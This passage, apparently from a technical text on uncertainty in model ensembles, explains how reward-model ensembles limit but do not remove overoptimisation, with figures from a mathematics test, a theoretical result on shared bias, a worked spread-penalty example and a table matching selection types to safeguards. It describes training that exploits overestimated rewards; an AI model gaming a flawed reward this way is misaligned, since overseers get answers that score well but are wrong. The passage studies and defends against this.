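apart from any constant error on that prompt. Here v is the variance of the average score's error if the errors are normal. For the ensemble with v = 0.92, this limit rises from 1.13 with two answers to 2.53 with 32. Adding more members would barely lower it, because v cannot fall below the shared 0.9.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers for each problem. The ensemble overstated the quality of its chosen answers less than single models did, and its choices were correct more often, by 2.8 percentage points. It chose a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had a correct candidate. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The test used one small language model that rarely solved the problems, so these percentages may not apply to stronger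 models.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for training. As an ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the one that the members' long-run average reward would produce. A large ensemble therefore removes the problem if that average equals the true reward, but if the members share a bias, training converges on a model that has learned it. This part of the paper is a proof and includes no new experiments on ensembles.

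The same theory shows why strong optimisation is risky. Training usually includes a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the original language model. The ideal trained model multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/λ). An answer whose reward is overestimated by 1 therefore gains an extra factor of about 2.7 when λ is 1, but about 55 when λ is 0.25.

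A common precaution is to subtract a multiple of the ensemble's spread from its average reward. Suppose five members score answer P at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and all score answer Q at 6.5. P averages 7 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 5.6, and Q is chosen. This is a good choice if Q's score is accurate. If Q really deserves 3, the penalty has made the result worse by favouring an answer that every member overrates.

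Developers therefore need to check a sample of the optimised answers against human judgements or verifiable results, and repeat the check when they optimise harder. Another model may not be a reliable substitute for human judgements or verifiable results. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families, and the correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

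### Matching the decision to the selection

The table gives a starting point for each kind of selection. If several kinds apply to the same model, the user should follow the most cautious of the matching rows.

| Kind of selection | What the spread can support | What else is needed | When to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs only, with labels in every region | Ranking cases by difficulty, if tests confirm the ranking | Calibration checks in each region of the target population | When the score exceeds a threshold set on target cases |
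| Recorded inputs only, with some regions unlabelled | A warning when it is high, but no reassurance when it is low | A search for unlabelled regions, then labels from them | Throughout the unlabelled regions |
| Unrecorded factors that affect the outcome | Finding disagreement about the labelled population only | Representative outcomes, or a valid instrument or bounds | Where labels are scarce, until representative outcomes are available |
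| An acquisition rule based on the spread | Choosing part of the next batch | Random picks and recorded selection probabilities | In regions the rule has not sampled |
| Experts' choices that change over time | Ranking cases in the next period, if a recent rehearsal supports it | A new rehearsal whenever data arrive | When new cases differ from those in the rehearsal |
| Answers optimised against a reward model | Avoiding answers on which the members disagree | Outside checks of the optimised answers | When optimisation is stronger than in the last check |
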